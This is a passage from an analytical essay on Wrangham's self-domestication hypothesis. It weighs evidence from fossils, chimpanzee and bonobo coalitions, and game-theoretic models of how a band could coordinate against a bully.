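Wrangham finds similar traits in *Homo sapiens*. The earliest fossils he assigns to the species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brow ridges than earlier humans. Later people were more lightly built. Neanderthals do not show this combination of traits. He concludes that our ancestors began to domesticate themselves shortly before 300,000 years ago, meaning they evolved less reactive aggression without another species breeding them for it.

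Something must then have reduced the number of children that violent men had. Wrangham compares nine explanations and finds that most include nothing that would stop a determined strong man. He could coerce women who preferred gentler partners and take meat from hunters who refused to work with him. This leaves two explanations, lethal weapons and language-based conspiracy, in which others can overpower him.

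Boehm considers weapons critical because a spear makes the outcome of a fight depend less on size, and a big man is a bigger target. Wrangham's main objection is that he sees no major improvement in weapons at the time when faces began to shrink. People were making well-balanced spears by 400,000 years ago, and the earliest known arrows are only 60,000 to 70,000 years old. Neanderthals apparently had lethal weapons too. People can also execute someone without hunting weapons, for example by drowning him or throwing him off a cliff.

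These are good reasons to doubt that weapons explain why the change happened when it did and in only one lineage. They don't show that language could have brought about the change without weapons. Wrangham himself says that executions would have been relatively easy because people already had weapons, so spears may have been necessary and already available long before anyone could plan well enough to use them on a bully.

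### How secure is self-domestication?

Wrangham admits that the traits might have evolved independently, for reasons unrelated to aggression. Fossil injuries are inconclusive because a comparison he cites found skull injuries in about 5 percent of both Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*, and injuries from fighting are hard to distinguish from those caused by hunting accidents.

Gleeson and Wilson report that some researchers now doubt whether the domestication syndrome exists at all, since no two domesticated species show exactly the same traits. These critics also point out that the Russian foxes came from a fox farm and already had some of the supposedly new traits when the experiment began. Defenders answer that finding the syndrome in farmed foxes is hardly evidence against it.

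Gleeson and Wilson accept that the domestication syndrome exists, but they think it arises because domestication disrupts the conditions under which wild animals reproduce. Males no longer compete for females or court them in the same way, food and predators change, and mothers come under more stress. Similar changes in conditions then produce similar changes in bodies across species, without requiring selection for tameness or a shared genetic mechanism. Gleeson and Wilson extend this explanation to human evolution.

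Their hypothesis allows for executions, because killing dominant men would change how males compete. But it removes much of Wrangham's fossil support. If many kinds of disruption can shorten a face, a short face is no longer a sign that bands were killing bad-tempered men.

Other researchers still find the anatomical evidence persuasive. *Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits* treats the short, retracted face and reduced brow ridge as support for self-domestication. It describes a possible mechanism in genes that affect the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that helps form the face and parts of the nervous system. *Elephants as an animal model for self-domestication* is also favorable to the theory but notes that it is hard to test with so few comparable species.

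Even if selection did make humans less aggressive, Wrangham does not estimate how many executions this would have taken. Suppose that domineering men would have 20 percent more children than other men if nobody punished them, and that executed men have, on average, half the children they would otherwise have had. Executing a third of the domineering men would lower their average number of children by a sixth, which would cancel their advantage, because 1.2 × (1 − 1/6) = 1. Bands would therefore have to execute more than a third of them for domineering men to have fewer children than other men. If their advantage was only 5 percent, executing about one in ten would be enough. There is too little ethnographic evidence to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

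The theory also lacks a model of when killing a dominant man benefits the killers. Wrangham assumes that it always does if they can act at little risk to themselves and before he can gather allies. He acknowledges that other theorists have described cases in which weaker members benefit from a dominant individual who contributes to joint efforts. A camp that kills its strongest hunter may lose meat and a defender, so its members might prefer to frighten him into restraint.

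### Did language come first?

If plotting started self-domestication, people must have been able to plot before they became tame. Wrangham acknowledges that nobody has explained why language had become sophisticated enough for plotting by then, or why this happened only in the ancestors of *Homo sapiens*. He suggests, as the simplest possibility, that language improved for reasons unrelated to controlling bullies. Once executions had begun to make people calmer, they could have talked and cooperated more easily, which would have improved their language further and made later executions easier to plan.

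Other researchers argue that people had to become more tolerant before complex language could develop, so conspiracy could not have started self-domestication. Wrangham accepts that, if they are right, his hypothesis would not explain how self-domestication began. It might still explain what kept it going.

The dates do not settle whether language or reduced aggression came first. *From Physical Aggression to Verbal Behavior*, which proposes a feedback loop between self-domestication and language, places the bodily signs of reduced aggression at around 80,000 years ago, much later than Wrangham does. If that date is right, language had plenty of time to develop first, but the fossils from Morocco would need another explanation.

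The firmest date for language is the latest time it could have emerged. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, reason that because all living peoples have language, the capacity for it must have existed before their ancestors first separated. They compared 15 genetic studies of when the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa split from other humans, and estimated that the split happened about 135,000 years ago. The individual studies' estimates range from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago.

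This is compatible with people having language 300,000 years ago, but it is not evidence that they did. Miyagawa and colleagues also describe early *Homo sapiens* as "nonlinguistic" people whose brains were ready for language, and think that language triggered the spread of modern behaviour about 100,000 years ago. If they are right, the first people with short faces could not have discussed whom to kill.

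Neanderthals provide another test, because Wrangham predicts that *Homo sapiens* had significantly better language than they did. According to *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*, researchers have long agreed that Neanderthals probably had some form of language. They disagree partly about the Neanderthal range of vowels, which an early reconstruction of a Neanderthal vocal tract found to be narrower than ours. *Language, Childhood, and Fire* goes further and argues from Neanderthals' hearing, anatomy and culture that speech existed outside our lineage.

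*The cost of language* cites some evidence of a difference: a study found a pattern of chemical marks, apparently unique to modern humans, on 588 genes associated with the face and voice. The same article explains that the older argument from the position of the Neanderthal larynx is doubtful because women and children today have a larynx in a similar position and talk perfectly well.

None of this measures the ability to make a plan. A person with few vowels could still convey "tonight, when he is asleep". The less language a plot requires, the harder it is to explain why Neanderthals, who had weapons and probably some speech, did not domesticate themselves as humans did. If a plot requires fully modern language, the difference between the species is easier to explain, but then such language must have existed more than 300,000 years ago. Wrangham's explanation therefore depends on an intermediate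 level of language, and there is currently no independent evidence of what that level is.

### Could ostracism have been enough?

In *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, Del Savio and Mameli (2020) question whether Wrangham is justified in emphasising executions so much. They note that Boehm also gives other sanctions an evolutionary role, and that men who lost support through ostracism may have had fewer children. Such men may also have had less cultural influence, because others were less likely to learn from them.

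Wrangham attributes to them the stronger claim that better language let groups ostracise antisocial people so effectively that selection turned against aggression. In the main text of their article, they don't go as far as saying that ostracism alone was enough. If it was, secrecy would matter much less, because people have to agree to shun someone but don't have to hide it from him, since he is meant to notice.

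Wrangham replies that nobody has shown that ostracism can reduce a strong man's reproductive success without a threat of execution behind it. If others refuse to feed him, he can take their food. Killing him may even be safer than a milder punishment, since a man who survives can come back and fight.

A story that Boehm takes from Peter Freuchen, who lived among Arctic peoples, supports this reply. Murderers and men who had stolen wives sometimes fled their bands and formed colonies of outcasts. In one colony, a man took another's wife and taunted him about it, then took a second man's wife and forbade the husband to speak to her. One of the husbands and another man eventually killed him. Living among outcasts had not stopped him from dominating others, and it took two men acting together to stop him.

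In the Arctic, a person who found no other band or colony to join was almost certain to die, so expulsion could reduce a man's reproductive success nearly as much as execution, without anyone having to kill him. Wrangham is right that ostracism has not been shown to be sufficient, but killing has not been either, because the rate of executions is unknown. Both sanctions probably contributed, and a band may have chosen between them based on whether the man could survive alone and how likely he was to return.

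### Glances, hints and rumours

If people plotted against one another for thousands of generations, they may have evolved skills for doing it discreetly. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias argues that they did evolve such skills, and gives three examples. People can communicate with a wink or a glance that others miss. They can speak indirectly, so that a close friend understands but an outsider can't prove what they meant. They can also pass on rumours with an understanding about who must not hear them.

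Someone sounding out a partner might say, "He was hard on you yesterday." This invites the listener to complain about the strong man, but the speaker can pass it off as sympathy if the listener turns out to be loyal to him. The post suggests that a mild rumour about someone can also test how well connected he is. If he never complains, perhaps nobody told him, which would mean he has few friends and is easier to conspire against.

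The post argues that these skills are too well developed to have appeared only with farming, about ten thousand years ago. People need little instruction to understand hints, whereas they have to be taught to farm and write. This suggests an earlier origin, but the post offers no experiments or cross-cultural data, and hints are just as useful for courtship, bargaining and avoiding offence as for planning a murder.

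The conspirators in the paper also differ from Wrangham's. It proposes that foragers used covert signals to get around their egalitarian rules, so that coalition politics continued in secret. It adds that high-status people tend to look directly at others while low-status people look away, which gives high-status people more opportunity to conspire with their eyes. The strong hunter and his brothers could therefore have used the same glances to decide which of the others to deal with first.

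## Whether animals without language can restrain a bully

If weaker individuals need language to restrain a stronger one, animals without language should be unable to do it. Chimpanzees are a good test because they form coalitions and sometimes kill adult males of their own group. Wrangham thinks that killings within the group made humans calmer, so he has to explain why alpha male chimpanzees are as domineering as ever. His explanation is that chimpanzees can't plan whom to kill, so they don't single out bullies.

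### Thirteen gang attacks

Wrangham tests this on 13 severe attacks in which chimpanzees ganged up on an adult male of their own community. Boehm had collected the cases, which occurred at six field sites between 1989 and 2016. Seven of the victims died, at once or within ten days. The other six lived on in their groups at a lower rank, some after weeks alone.

| Victim's rank at the time | Attacks | Deaths |
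|---|---|---|
| Reigning alpha | 3 | 1 |
| Former alpha | 6 | 3 |
| Middle or low rank | 4 | 3 |

The alpha is always the worst bully in a chimpanzee group, because he forces all the others to keep signalling their submission. Wrangham argues that if chimpanzees attacked males for bullying, alphas would be the most frequent victims. Instead, reigning alphas were attackers about twice as often as victims (six times by one of his counts, seven by another). He adds that the leader of the attack invariably became or stayed alpha. This is slightly overstated, because observers identified the first attacker in only six of the 13 cases, but it holds for all six.

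The comparison of alphas as attackers and as victims is weaker evidence against the idea that chimpanzees target bullies than it first appears. In 2011, one community at Mahale in Tanzania had ten adult males, including the alpha and three former alphas. If attackers in such a community picked victims at random, about five of 13 victims would be present or former alphas. The actual number was nine. So chimpanzees may well be more likely to attack males who have dominated them, though the sample is tiny. But they usually attack such a male after he has lost his position, and the new alpha took part in at least four of the six attacks on former alphas.

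Wrangham also looks for signs of planning by comparing these attacks with raids on neighbouring communities. Raiders sniff the ground, stop to listen, stalk a victim silently and attack as soon as they reach him. Nobody has reported such hunting behaviour before an attack within the group. Observers could tell who had approached whom in five cases, and in four of them the victim had walked up to his attackers. Sometimes they then spent several minutes together before the violence started. In Goblin's case it started at least 11 minutes after he arrived, which is a long delay if the attack was planned.

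### How Pimu died

In the fifth case, the attackers came to the victim, Pimu, the alpha of the Mahale community. *Death of the alpha* gives the first report of chimpanzees killing the reigning alpha of their own group. Kaburu, Inoue and Newton-Fisher compiled it from separate interviews with a tourist guide and two trackers who knew the animals individually, and from a video of part of the attack.

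On the morning of 2 October 2011, Pimu twice charged at Primus, the second-ranking male, who gave submissive grunts and ran. Half an hour later they were grooming when Pimu bit Primus on the hand. Primus bit him in the face, and they fought for at least 35 seconds while two females tried to pull them apart. Both males suffered deep cuts. Primus ran towards the other males, screaming for support, and climbed a tree near them. Alofu, whom Pimu had deposed as alpha in 2007, and an old male called Kalunde then charged at Pimu, and two more males followed.

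Primus soon left, but the four others surrounded Pimu and kept hitting and biting him. Two males, Darwin and Fanana, threatened the attackers. Kalunde stretched out an arm towards Alofu, as chimpanzees commonly do to ask for support, and Alofu pushed the defenders away. Later a female and another male came down from a tree and bit one of the attackers, until Alofu charged at them too.

After about two hours Pimu could no longer flee, and he gave Alofu the grunt chimpanzees use to accept a lower rank. The four attacked him again anyway. One of the trackers saw Kalunde hit Pimu on the back of the head with a large stone. Pimu was dead by 13:25, and Alofu became alpha.

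The attackers didn't need anyone to tell them about an absent individual or a past event. They had heard Primus scream, and they could see that Pimu was hurt and that the others were joining in. Kaburu and colleagues think Alofu took the opportunity to regain his rank. The male hierarchy had been stable for the previous two months, and Pimu's grooming with the other males had not changed significantly. With only eight males to compare, the grooming test could easily have missed a change, but there is no positive evidence of a plot.

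The attack continued after Pimu had submitted, which is hard to explain. Kaburu and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may lose control of their aggression once violence passes some threshold. Or perhaps Kalunde wanted him dead. But a wish to kill that arises during a fight is different from an agreement made the day before. And although the killing removed a bully, it returned a previous alpha to power.

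### Boehm's reading of the same attacks

Boehm sees much more continuity between chimpanzees and humans. In later papers that Wrangham quotes, Boehm wrote that bullies in both species are "singled out for lethal attacks", and that our apelike ancestors very likely ganged up on individuals they disliked. If he is right, humans inherited the basic ability to execute a bully, and language only improved it.

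One of Boehm's main examples is Goblin, the former alpha at Gombe. A younger male called Wilkie had defeated him, and Goblin would probably have died of his wounds if a visiting veterinarian had not treated him. When he returned and tried to regain the top position, the younger males united to drive him away. He stayed on the edge of the community for a time, then rejoined it at a much lower rank. Boehm grants that it would be anthropomorphic to call Goblin a political deviant, but he compares the episode to ostracism because most of the males combined against their former leader when he tried to dominate them again.

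Wilkie, the new alpha, began the attack on Goblin, so this example does not show why the other males acted as they did. They may have wanted to keep Goblin from bullying them, or they may have sided with the likely winner. Their later treatment of Wilkie would help distinguish these motives, because males who object to domination should turn on him too when he starts to bully them. The attackers did not eliminate the alpha position in any of the 13 cases, whereas a band of foragers does so when it kills a would-be chief and puts nobody in his place.

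On this point the evidence supports Wrangham. Chimpanzee gang attacks decide who will be alpha, or confirm who already is, but they don't level anyone in the sense used here. His claim that chimpanzees cannot plan such attacks is less secure. In three cases observers found only a body, and chimpanzees may not have killed one of those victims. In two others observers missed the start. Eight males drove Jilba, a mid-ranking male, into exile for 50 days, and the primatologists who reported the attack asked whether the group was ostracising an ill-mannered member. The alpha began that attack as well, but nobody knows why the other seven joined him.

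A list of severe attacks also leaves out milder sanctions. Pimu, the alpha, had faced one three weeks before he died. He was harassing a female, and her screams were apparently enough to make two subordinates, Primus and Darwin, attack him together. He took refuge in a tree, and the harassment stopped, at least for the moment. Nobody lost his rank, and Darwin later tried to save Pimu's life.

### Females who stop males

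The best example of this kind is an account by the primatologist Frans de Waal, quoted by Boehm, of captive chimpanzees at the Yerkes Regional Primate Research Center in Atlanta. The females there had fought off several adult males whom the staff introduced before accepting a small male called Jimoh, whom two of them already knew. Each female on her own was subordinate to him.

One day Jimoh discovered an adolescent male, Socko, secretly mating with one of Jimoh's favourite females. Normally Jimoh would just have chased him off, but this time he pursued Socko all around the enclosure and wouldn't give up. Several females nearby began to give a bark that chimpanzees use against aggressors. At first they looked around to see how the others were reacting. Then more joined in, including the top-ranking female, until the barking was deafening. Jimoh broke off the chase with a nervous grin.

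Boehm heard many similar barks, which he calls waas, at Gombe. When an alpha charges about in a display, the others flee up trees screaming with fear, and once they are safe, some of the screams turn into waas. Boehm interprets the waa as hostile defiance. An alpha can ignore a few scattered protests from the trees, but it is harder to ignore the whole group when they are close enough to attack him. Both the females and the alpha can therefore judge from the barks how much support the females have.

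At Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, females kept up this sort of pressure for years. They formed a large coalition that selected one alpha male and limited what a successor could do. These captive females fit the definition of a leveling coalition better than any of the 13 gangs, because they reduced what a male could gain from his rank without removing him from it. They are the clearest evidence against the claim that restraint requires language.

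Captivity helped the females, though. Because zoo staff feed them, they can spend all day together, whereas wild chimpanzee mothers often forage alone. An enclosure also makes it hard for a male to bully anyone out of sight. Boehm acknowledges that he gives captive behaviour more weight than usual because he wants to know what apes are capable of. It is good evidence of that, but not of how often wild chimpanzees do the same. The chorus against Jimoh is also a single anecdote about a small male.

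The data on wild bonobos are much better. Males are larger than females, and females usually leave the group they were born in, so the females in a community are mostly unrelated. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined 30 years of observations from six communities. Males submitted in 61 percent of 1,786 conflicts between the sexes. In the five communities with more detailed data, the average female outranked about 70 percent of the males, and 85 percent of female coalitions targeted males.

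Female bonobos' power over males varied widely. Females won only 18 percent of their conflicts with males in one community in 2016, but 98 percent in another in 2020. Surbeck and colleagues used this variation to compare three explanations. The first is that males who keep losing fights to other males start losing to females too, so females should win more often where males make up a larger share of the group. The second is that males gain less from aggression when several females are sexually receptive at once. The third is that females gain power by forming coalitions. Of these three factors, only the frequency of female coalitions predicted female power.

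That result rests on 15 years of data, and its strength depends on the statistical model. The link between coalitions and conflicts won is very clear in one version (p < 0.001) but narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance in another (p = 0.059). The cause could also run the other way, since females who already dominate the males may find it safer to attack them together. Still, the association appears for both measures of power, and a plausible mechanism is that males sometimes stay away from the community for weeks after such an attack, even though only two of 57 attacks in two of the communities may have injured anyone.

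It is less clear that the females are responding to bullying. *Do friends help each other?* (Tokuyama and Furuichi, 2016) examines which females form coalitions, and when, at another site, Wamba. Surbeck and colleagues report 58 attacks by female coalitions there over four half-year periods, mostly after a male had been aggressive to an adult female. At two other sites the usual trigger was aggression against the females' young. But in many cases observers could not identify any trigger. Some of the attacks may simply maintain the females' own rank, which would make the arrangement an ordinary hierarchy with females near the top.

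Spotted hyenas provide the clearest evidence outside the apes that social support can outweigh strength without language. When two hyenas come into conflict, the one with more potential supporters tends to win, whatever its sex or body mass. Females usually have more supporters because they stay with the group they were born in, while males move away and lose their allies. A heavier male therefore usually gives way to a lighter female. As with the apes, this isn't evidence of equality, because the animals with the most allies dominate the rest.

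### What these animals can do, and what they can't

In most of these cases the offence happens in front of the animals who respond to it. Jimoh chased Socko around an enclosure full of witnesses, and Pimu's victim screamed within earshot of two males. The offender hears the calls too, and the allies are already close enough to act.

Female bonobos who are rarely together have little chance to form coalitions, but being together does not guarantee that they will. Surbeck and colleagues recorded how many adult and subadult bonobos were in each travelling party. In the community where female coalitions were rarest, about one every 204 observation days, the typical party had only two females. Where coalitions were most common, one every 11 days, the typical party had five. But a third community also had five females in a typical party, and they formed a coalition only once every 125 days.

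When these conditions hold, the animals can complete all four tasks of forming a coalition without words. They see the offence, and they learn how others feel by listening to them. A chorus is especially effective for this because everyone who hears it knows that the others hear it too. The target is whoever is misbehaving at that moment. The joint threat follows the first protest almost immediately, so the offender has no opportunity to attack his opponents one by one beforehand, and secrecy would add very little.

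If the strongest hunter in the camp of thirty hits someone at the fire, the others could therefore shout him down without language, much as the Yerkes females did. But if he takes meat from people ten times in a month, three times at the fire and seven times out on the paths, the group can respond only to the three thefts it sees. He could then give up those three, which would reduce his thefts by less than a third, or move them to the paths, which wouldn't reduce his thefts at all.

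Apes take advantage of being out of sight. Socko and the female slipped away before they mated. Passion and her daughter chose mothers who were alone, and the victims could not report the attacks. So animals without language fail most obviously at the first task, noticing a pattern of bullying.

They also have trouble with the third task when the plan concerns a later time. Kalunde could ask Alofu for help by holding out an arm because both were looking at the animal they were attacking. No known chimpanzee gesture would let him propose an attack on Pimu for the following night. A chimpanzee coalition can therefore act only when an opportunity arises, such as when the alpha is sick or has just been wounded. A healthy alpha who never loses a fight is fairly safe from such a coalition.

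According to *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, coalitions of chimpanzees, lions, wolves and spotted hyenas can kill adults of their own species at very little risk to themselves. These animals seem to lack a way to agree beforehand on a victim from their own group.

### How much language would be enough

These gaps suggest roughly how little language would make a difference. A few signs might be enough to report yesterday's theft or propose an attack for tonight. Neither requires grammar as we know it, but both require displacement, the ability to communicate about things that are not present, which wild chimpanzees appear to have only to a limited extent.

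According to one hypothesis that requires even less language, the elders of early human bands killed violent men's newborn children instead of executing the men themselves. A single word such as "kill", or a crude compound such as "kill-baby" or "like father", would be enough to organise this at a secluded birth. An infant can't fight back, and the elders could hide the killing because many infants died anyway. If they did this often enough, violent men would leave fewer descendants, which is the effect Wrangham attributes to executions.

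This might explain how selection against violent men began before people could plot against an adult, although there is no direct evidence that it happened. It wouldn't have helped the people living with such a man, because he would still be there, as strong as before and perhaps suspicious. The example also shows that the number of words is a poor measure of what a plot requires. "Like father" is only two words long, but someone who says it is referring to a man who isn't present and using his past behaviour to predict what his child will do.

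A protolanguage could go further and let a group deal with the bully himself. Some anthropologists think more complex communication was already helping people reduce bullying perhaps 2 million years ago. The date is speculative, but the idea is reasonable if communication improved gradually, because each improvement would have let people report a few more offences that others had missed. Bullies would then have had something to fear before modern speech evolved. But an early start makes it harder for Wrangham to explain why the bodily signs of reduced aggression appear only about 300,000 years ago.

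Some of what foragers do would be very difficult with a handful of signs. Before the !Kung killing of Gau, for instance, one man had to persuade another to give up a different target. A band may also need to agree on conditions, such as that nobody acts while the man's brothers are in camp, and to assure the killer that nobody will take revenge on him. Listeners who hear conflicting stories have to question the tellers. These tasks involve reasons and exceptions, so they require something much closer to full language.

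Full language also lets a group object to conduct that has not yet hurt anyone. The females at Arnhem limited their alpha for years, but Boehm points out that they couldn't turn their preferences into a moral code or discuss what sort of group they wanted. The !Kung can mock a man as "Big Chief" for boasting because they have an idea of what boasting leads to. An ape can respond to a bully's attack, or to signs of one, but probably not to the first hints of ambition in a successful hunter.

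The claim that restraint requires language is therefore false in general. Animals without language can stop a stronger individual when they are together and witness what he does, as the Arnhem females did for years. A narrower claim could still be true, that the weaker members need some way of communicating about absent individuals and other times in order to restrain someone who bullies his victims one at a time and out of sight, or to attack him at a time chosen in advance. A modest protolanguage might be enough. The support for this narrower claim is mostly negative, because it rests on nobody having yet seen another species do either of these things to a member of its own group.

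## Why shared resentment is not enough

Suppose that all six of the other hunters in the camp of thirty have learned through gossip what the strongest man has been doing out on the paths, and all six want him to stop. They may still do nothing, because each must decide whether to act without knowing what the other five will do. If enough of them confront him together they win, but a man who confronts him alone may die. So each man's decision depends on what he expects the others to do, and theirs depend on what they expect him to do.

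### Private, shared and common knowledge

Two of the hunters, Adam and Ben, see the strongest man hit a boy. If each watches from behind his own bush, unaware of the other, they have private knowledge of the blow. If each also sees the other watching but doesn't realise that he has been seen himself, they have shared knowledge. Adam knows that Ben knows about the blow, but not that Ben knows he knows, and the same is true of Ben. If they are standing together in the open, they have common knowledge. Each knows that the other saw the blow, knows that the other knows he saw it, and so on without limit.

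The example adapts one from Pinker's popular book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025). Pinker, a psychologist who has run many of the experiments on the subject, calls the middle case "reciprocal" knowledge. Shared knowledge can extend to any fixed number of steps ("I know that you know", and so on), whereas in common knowledge the steps continue without end.

People can create common knowledge by saying aloud what everyone present already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes students who each know that their instructor will be late, though each may think that only she knows. When one of them says so aloud, they all learn that the others know it too.

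### Six hunters who need four

Three of the hunters can hold the strongest man down, but suppose a fourth is needed to keep his friends away. Each of the six decides alone whether to join an attack. A man who joins gains 4 if at least four join in total and loses 16 if fewer do. A man who stays out gains 0. If the chance of success is p, joining is worth 4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 on average, so a man should join only if he thinks success is at least 80 percent likely.

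A hunter who joins needs at least three of the other five to join too. If he thinks each of them will join with probability 0.7, independently of the rest, the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309. The chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and the chance of all five is 0.7⁵ = 0.168. These add up to about 0.84, which is enough for him to join. If he thinks each will join with probability 0.6, the total is only about 0.68, and he stays out.

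| Chance he gives each of the others | Chance of success if he joins | Average payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | −2.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | +0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | +2.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | +3.8 |

The tipping point is about 0.67, so two camps that hate their bullies equally could behave in opposite ways. If everyone in a camp puts the chance of the others joining at 0.7, everyone joins. If everyone puts it at 0.6, nobody joins, and each man can then conclude that he was right not to count on the others.

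Telling each man in secret how the others feel doesn't necessarily help. Suppose all six men hate the bully, but each thinks there is only a 0.6 probability that any other man does, and a man who doesn't hate him would never join. Even if everyone who hates him were certain to join, each man would put the chance of success at 0.68, so all six would stay out.

Now each hunter privately learns the truth about the other five, but assumes that they are still as ignorant as he was. He expects them to stay out for the same reason he would have stayed out the day before, so he stays out again. If each then learns that the others also know the truth, he still expects them to stay out, because he assumes they think everyone else is ignorant. The hunters can get stuck like this at any fixed number of steps. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) makes the general point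 that shared knowledge always has a limited depth, and one more level may change who knows what.

Common knowledge of their resentment would remove this obstacle, but it wouldn't make anyone join, because each man also needs to expect the others to act. Six men who have all complained openly to one another can still each expect the other five to stay at home, and then staying at home is the sensible choice.

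### Free riders and informers

The game's biggest omission is free-riding. A man who stays out gets 0 even if the attack succeeds, yet in a real camp he would be rid of the bully too. If he also gets the 4 when the others succeed without him, staying out becomes the better choice at 0.7. Joining is still worth 0.74 on average, but staying out is now worth 4 × 0.53 = 2.1, because there's a 53 percent chance that at least four of the other five will attack.

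Being more confident that the others will join doesn't reliably solve this. If he gives each of them a 0.9 chance of joining, he does slightly better to join (3.83 against 3.67), since he might still turn out to be the fourth man. But if a few bruises make a successful attack worth even 0.2 less to him when he takes part, he does better to stay out, whatever chance he gives each of the others.

The hunters could get around this by naming exactly four men for the job. Each of the four then knows that the attack will fail without him, so he can't leave it to the rest. But with no spare man, each needs all three of the others to turn up. For that to be 80 percent likely, each of the three has to be about 93 percent reliable, compared with 67 percent in the original game.

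Pinker separates coordination from cooperation partly because coordination gives people no reason to cheat. This is true of his examples, which include carrying a couch upstairs and meeting a friend for coffee. But ganging up on a dangerous man involves both coordination and cooperation, so the hunters have to solve a problem of knowledge and a problem of motive at once.

Men who resent the strongest man may also be tempted to inform on one another, as Rothman (2025) notes in *Do You Know What I Know?*, a New Yorker essay on Pinker's book. Joining is worth only 0.74 to a man who expects 0.7 of the others to join. If the strongest man offered meat worth 1 for a warning, informing would be worth more than joining, at least until the others found out who had informed.

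The calculation also assumes that the other five decide independently. If they all follow one respected elder, who joins with probability 0.7, the chance of success falls from 0.84 to 0.7 and the sixth man stays out. A leader helps the coalition only if people are confident about what he will do.

### Why confirmations don't settle it

The hunters might try to reassure one another by sending messages. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a puzzle, the electronic mail game, in which this fails badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through a version with two players whose computers send messages automatically. The same version, with the same starting odds, can be applied to the hunters' camp.

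Suppose the strongest man sleeps alone on 49 percent of nights, and on those nights two attackers are enough to overpower him. Adam camps beside him and can see whether he is alone, but Ben can't. If both attack on a night when he is alone, each gains 4. A man who attacks without the other, or on a night when the strongest man has company, loses 16. When the strongest man is alone, Adam sends Ben a message. Ben confirms that he got it, Adam confirms the confirmation, and they continue until a message is lost. Each message has a one in ten chance of being lost.

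On a night when Ben hears nothing, either the strongest man has company (probability 0.51) or he is alone and the message got lost (probability 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). The chance that he is alone, given that Ben heard nothing, is therefore about 9 percent, so Ben stays in bed.

If Adam has sent his message and had no reply, either his message got lost (0.1) or Ben's reply did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). It's 53 percent likely that his message got lost, in which case Ben has heard nothing and is in bed. Adam needs to be 80 percent sure that Ben will get up and can be at most 47 percent sure, so he stays in bed as well.

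If Ben has received one message and replied, but heard nothing further, he faces the same odds. His reply probably got lost, in which case Adam has no reply and stays in bed. The same argument applies however many messages get through. Both men may know that the bully is alone, and each may know that the other knows, yet neither goes.

They would do better with fewer messages. If they agree beforehand that Adam will send one message and Ben won't reply, Adam can set out as soon as he has sent it, with a 90 percent chance that Ben is on his way. Ben's silence no longer worries him because he expects it. If they add a single confirmation and Adam waits for it, the chance of a joint attack falls to 81 percent, and the risk of going alone passes from Adam to Ben. But each has to know the rule and know that the other will follow it, so they need to have met at some point.

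The proof also assumes that both men follow every step of the reasoning and expect each other to do so. If Adam thinks that Ben will come after two or three messages without reasoning any further, Adam should come too. Real conspirators probably think more like this, so messages may still be useful to them, even though another confirmation can't create the common knowledge that a meeting would have.

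According to *Faulty Communication*, the result also holds for more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. Six hunters who talk only in twos and threes could have the same trouble as Adam and Ben.

### Public occasions and hidden opinions

A gathering avoids the chain of confirmations because everyone present hears the same thing and sees the others hearing it. The political scientist Chwe (2001) argued in *Rational Ritual* that public rituals help people coordinate by creating common knowledge. On this view, a ceremony can matter a great deal even when everyone already knows the words. *Beyond unison*, an article about making music together, explains that sitting or standing in a circle helps because each person is visible to all the others and can see that this is so.

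Chwe tested the idea on advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final, whose viewers know that millions of others are watching. According to Pinker's summary, makers of products that people use in front of others, such as beer, cars and shoes, advertised there more heavily than makers of batteries or breakfast cereal. They were also willing to pay more per viewer, which suggests that they wanted something besides a large audience. Chwe controlled for several other explanations, but the evidence is still correlational, and it concerns advertising rather than a camp deciding what to do about a violent man.

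One of Pinker's political examples is closer. In *Steven Pinker — the problem with 'common knowledge'*, a review of the book, Maier (2025) writes that polls showed a widespread belief that President Joe Biden was mentally unfit even before his televised debate in 2024. The belief didn't grow much after the debate, but Biden left the race four weeks later. Pinker argues that the debate made the belief common knowledge. That fits the polls, but party officials and donors may also have learned something new about Biden's chances of winning, so the case can't settle the point by itself.

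Without public occasions of this sort, frightened people keep hiding their opinions, like the men who laugh at the bully's jokes. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure. Each man who laughs protects himself but also lowers the others' estimate of how many would join a revolt.

Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions, such as those in Eastern Europe in 1989, took almost everyone by surprise. In his account, each person has a threshold, the amount of open opposition he needs to see before he will show his own. Suppose one hunter will speak out whatever the others do, the next needs to see one man speak, the next needs two, and so on up to five. Once the first man speaks, all six will have spoken within minutes. If the second man had needed to see two others speak, the first would have spoken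 alone, and an observer would have concluded that only one man in the camp was discontented. Nobody could have predicted which would happen, because the only difference between the two camps is one man's threshold, which was hidden until the first man spoke.

### Butchers, bakers and loudspeakers

The best-known experiments on whether people respond to these differences are in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014). Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports four experiments with 1,033 participants in total. Participants played a butcher or a baker. A baker, for example, could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit, but only if the butcher made hot dogs. Whether hot dogs were worth making depended on the day's price.

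The researchers varied how the players learned the price. In the private knowledge condition, a messenger told the baker the price, but the baker did not know whether the butcher knew it. In two other conditions, the messenger told both players, and the baker also learned a little about what the butcher knew, with one more step in the second condition. In the last condition, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

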